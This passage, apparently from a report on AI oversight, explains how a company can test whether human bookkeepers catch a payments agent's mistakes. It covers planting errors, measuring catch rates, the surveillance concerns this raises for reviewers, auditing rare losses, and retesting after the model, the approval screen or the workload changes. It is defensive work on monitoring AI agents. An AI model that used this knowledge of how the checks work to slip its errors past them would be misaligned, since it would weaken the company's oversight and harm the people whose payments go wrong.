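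Suppose 200 bookkeepers use the payments agent, and each gets one planted error a month. The company decided before release to act if the catch rate fell from 50% to 25%. With 200 planted errors, a measured rate of 25% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the company could easily detect that drop within a month.

The planted errors may themselves keep people alert. If each bookkeeper reviews 400 payments a month and about 1 in 2,000 has a real error, planting one error a month means they see six times as many wrong payments as they otherwise would. To measure the effect, the company could plant errors every month for half of the bookkeepers and every six months for the rest. If the second group catches a smaller share of them, the monthly figure overstates how well people review when nobody is testing them. That result would also be a reason to keep planting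 errors.

Reviewers should know that the company monitors them and what it does with the results. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use it to judge performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may start rejecting anything unusual. Hsu and colleagues want labour protections and safeguards against punitive use.

Auditing a sample of real payments reveals much less about rare losses. If there are 8 losses per 100,000 payments, an audit of 5,000 payments would find an average of 0.4. The company would learn more by following up every complaint, refund claim and mismatch in its accounts.

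Some changes require a new test immediately. In the proposal by Hsu and colleagues, a profile can lapse when the model changes, the agent gains access to new data or riskier actions, or the company removes an important control. Their two sample profiles last only a month even if nothing changes. Changes to reviewers' work should also require a new test, because a bookkeeper who checked 20 payments a day in the test may do much worse with 200.

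The company doesn't have to repeat every test after each change. After a model update, it should measure the agent's error rate again and look for new kinds of mistake to plant. If only the approval screen has changed, the error rate still holds, but the company should measure the catch rate again. If the workload has grown, it should run a longer test with errors planted near the end. Until the new results are in, it can lower the cap on payments or go back to the previous version.
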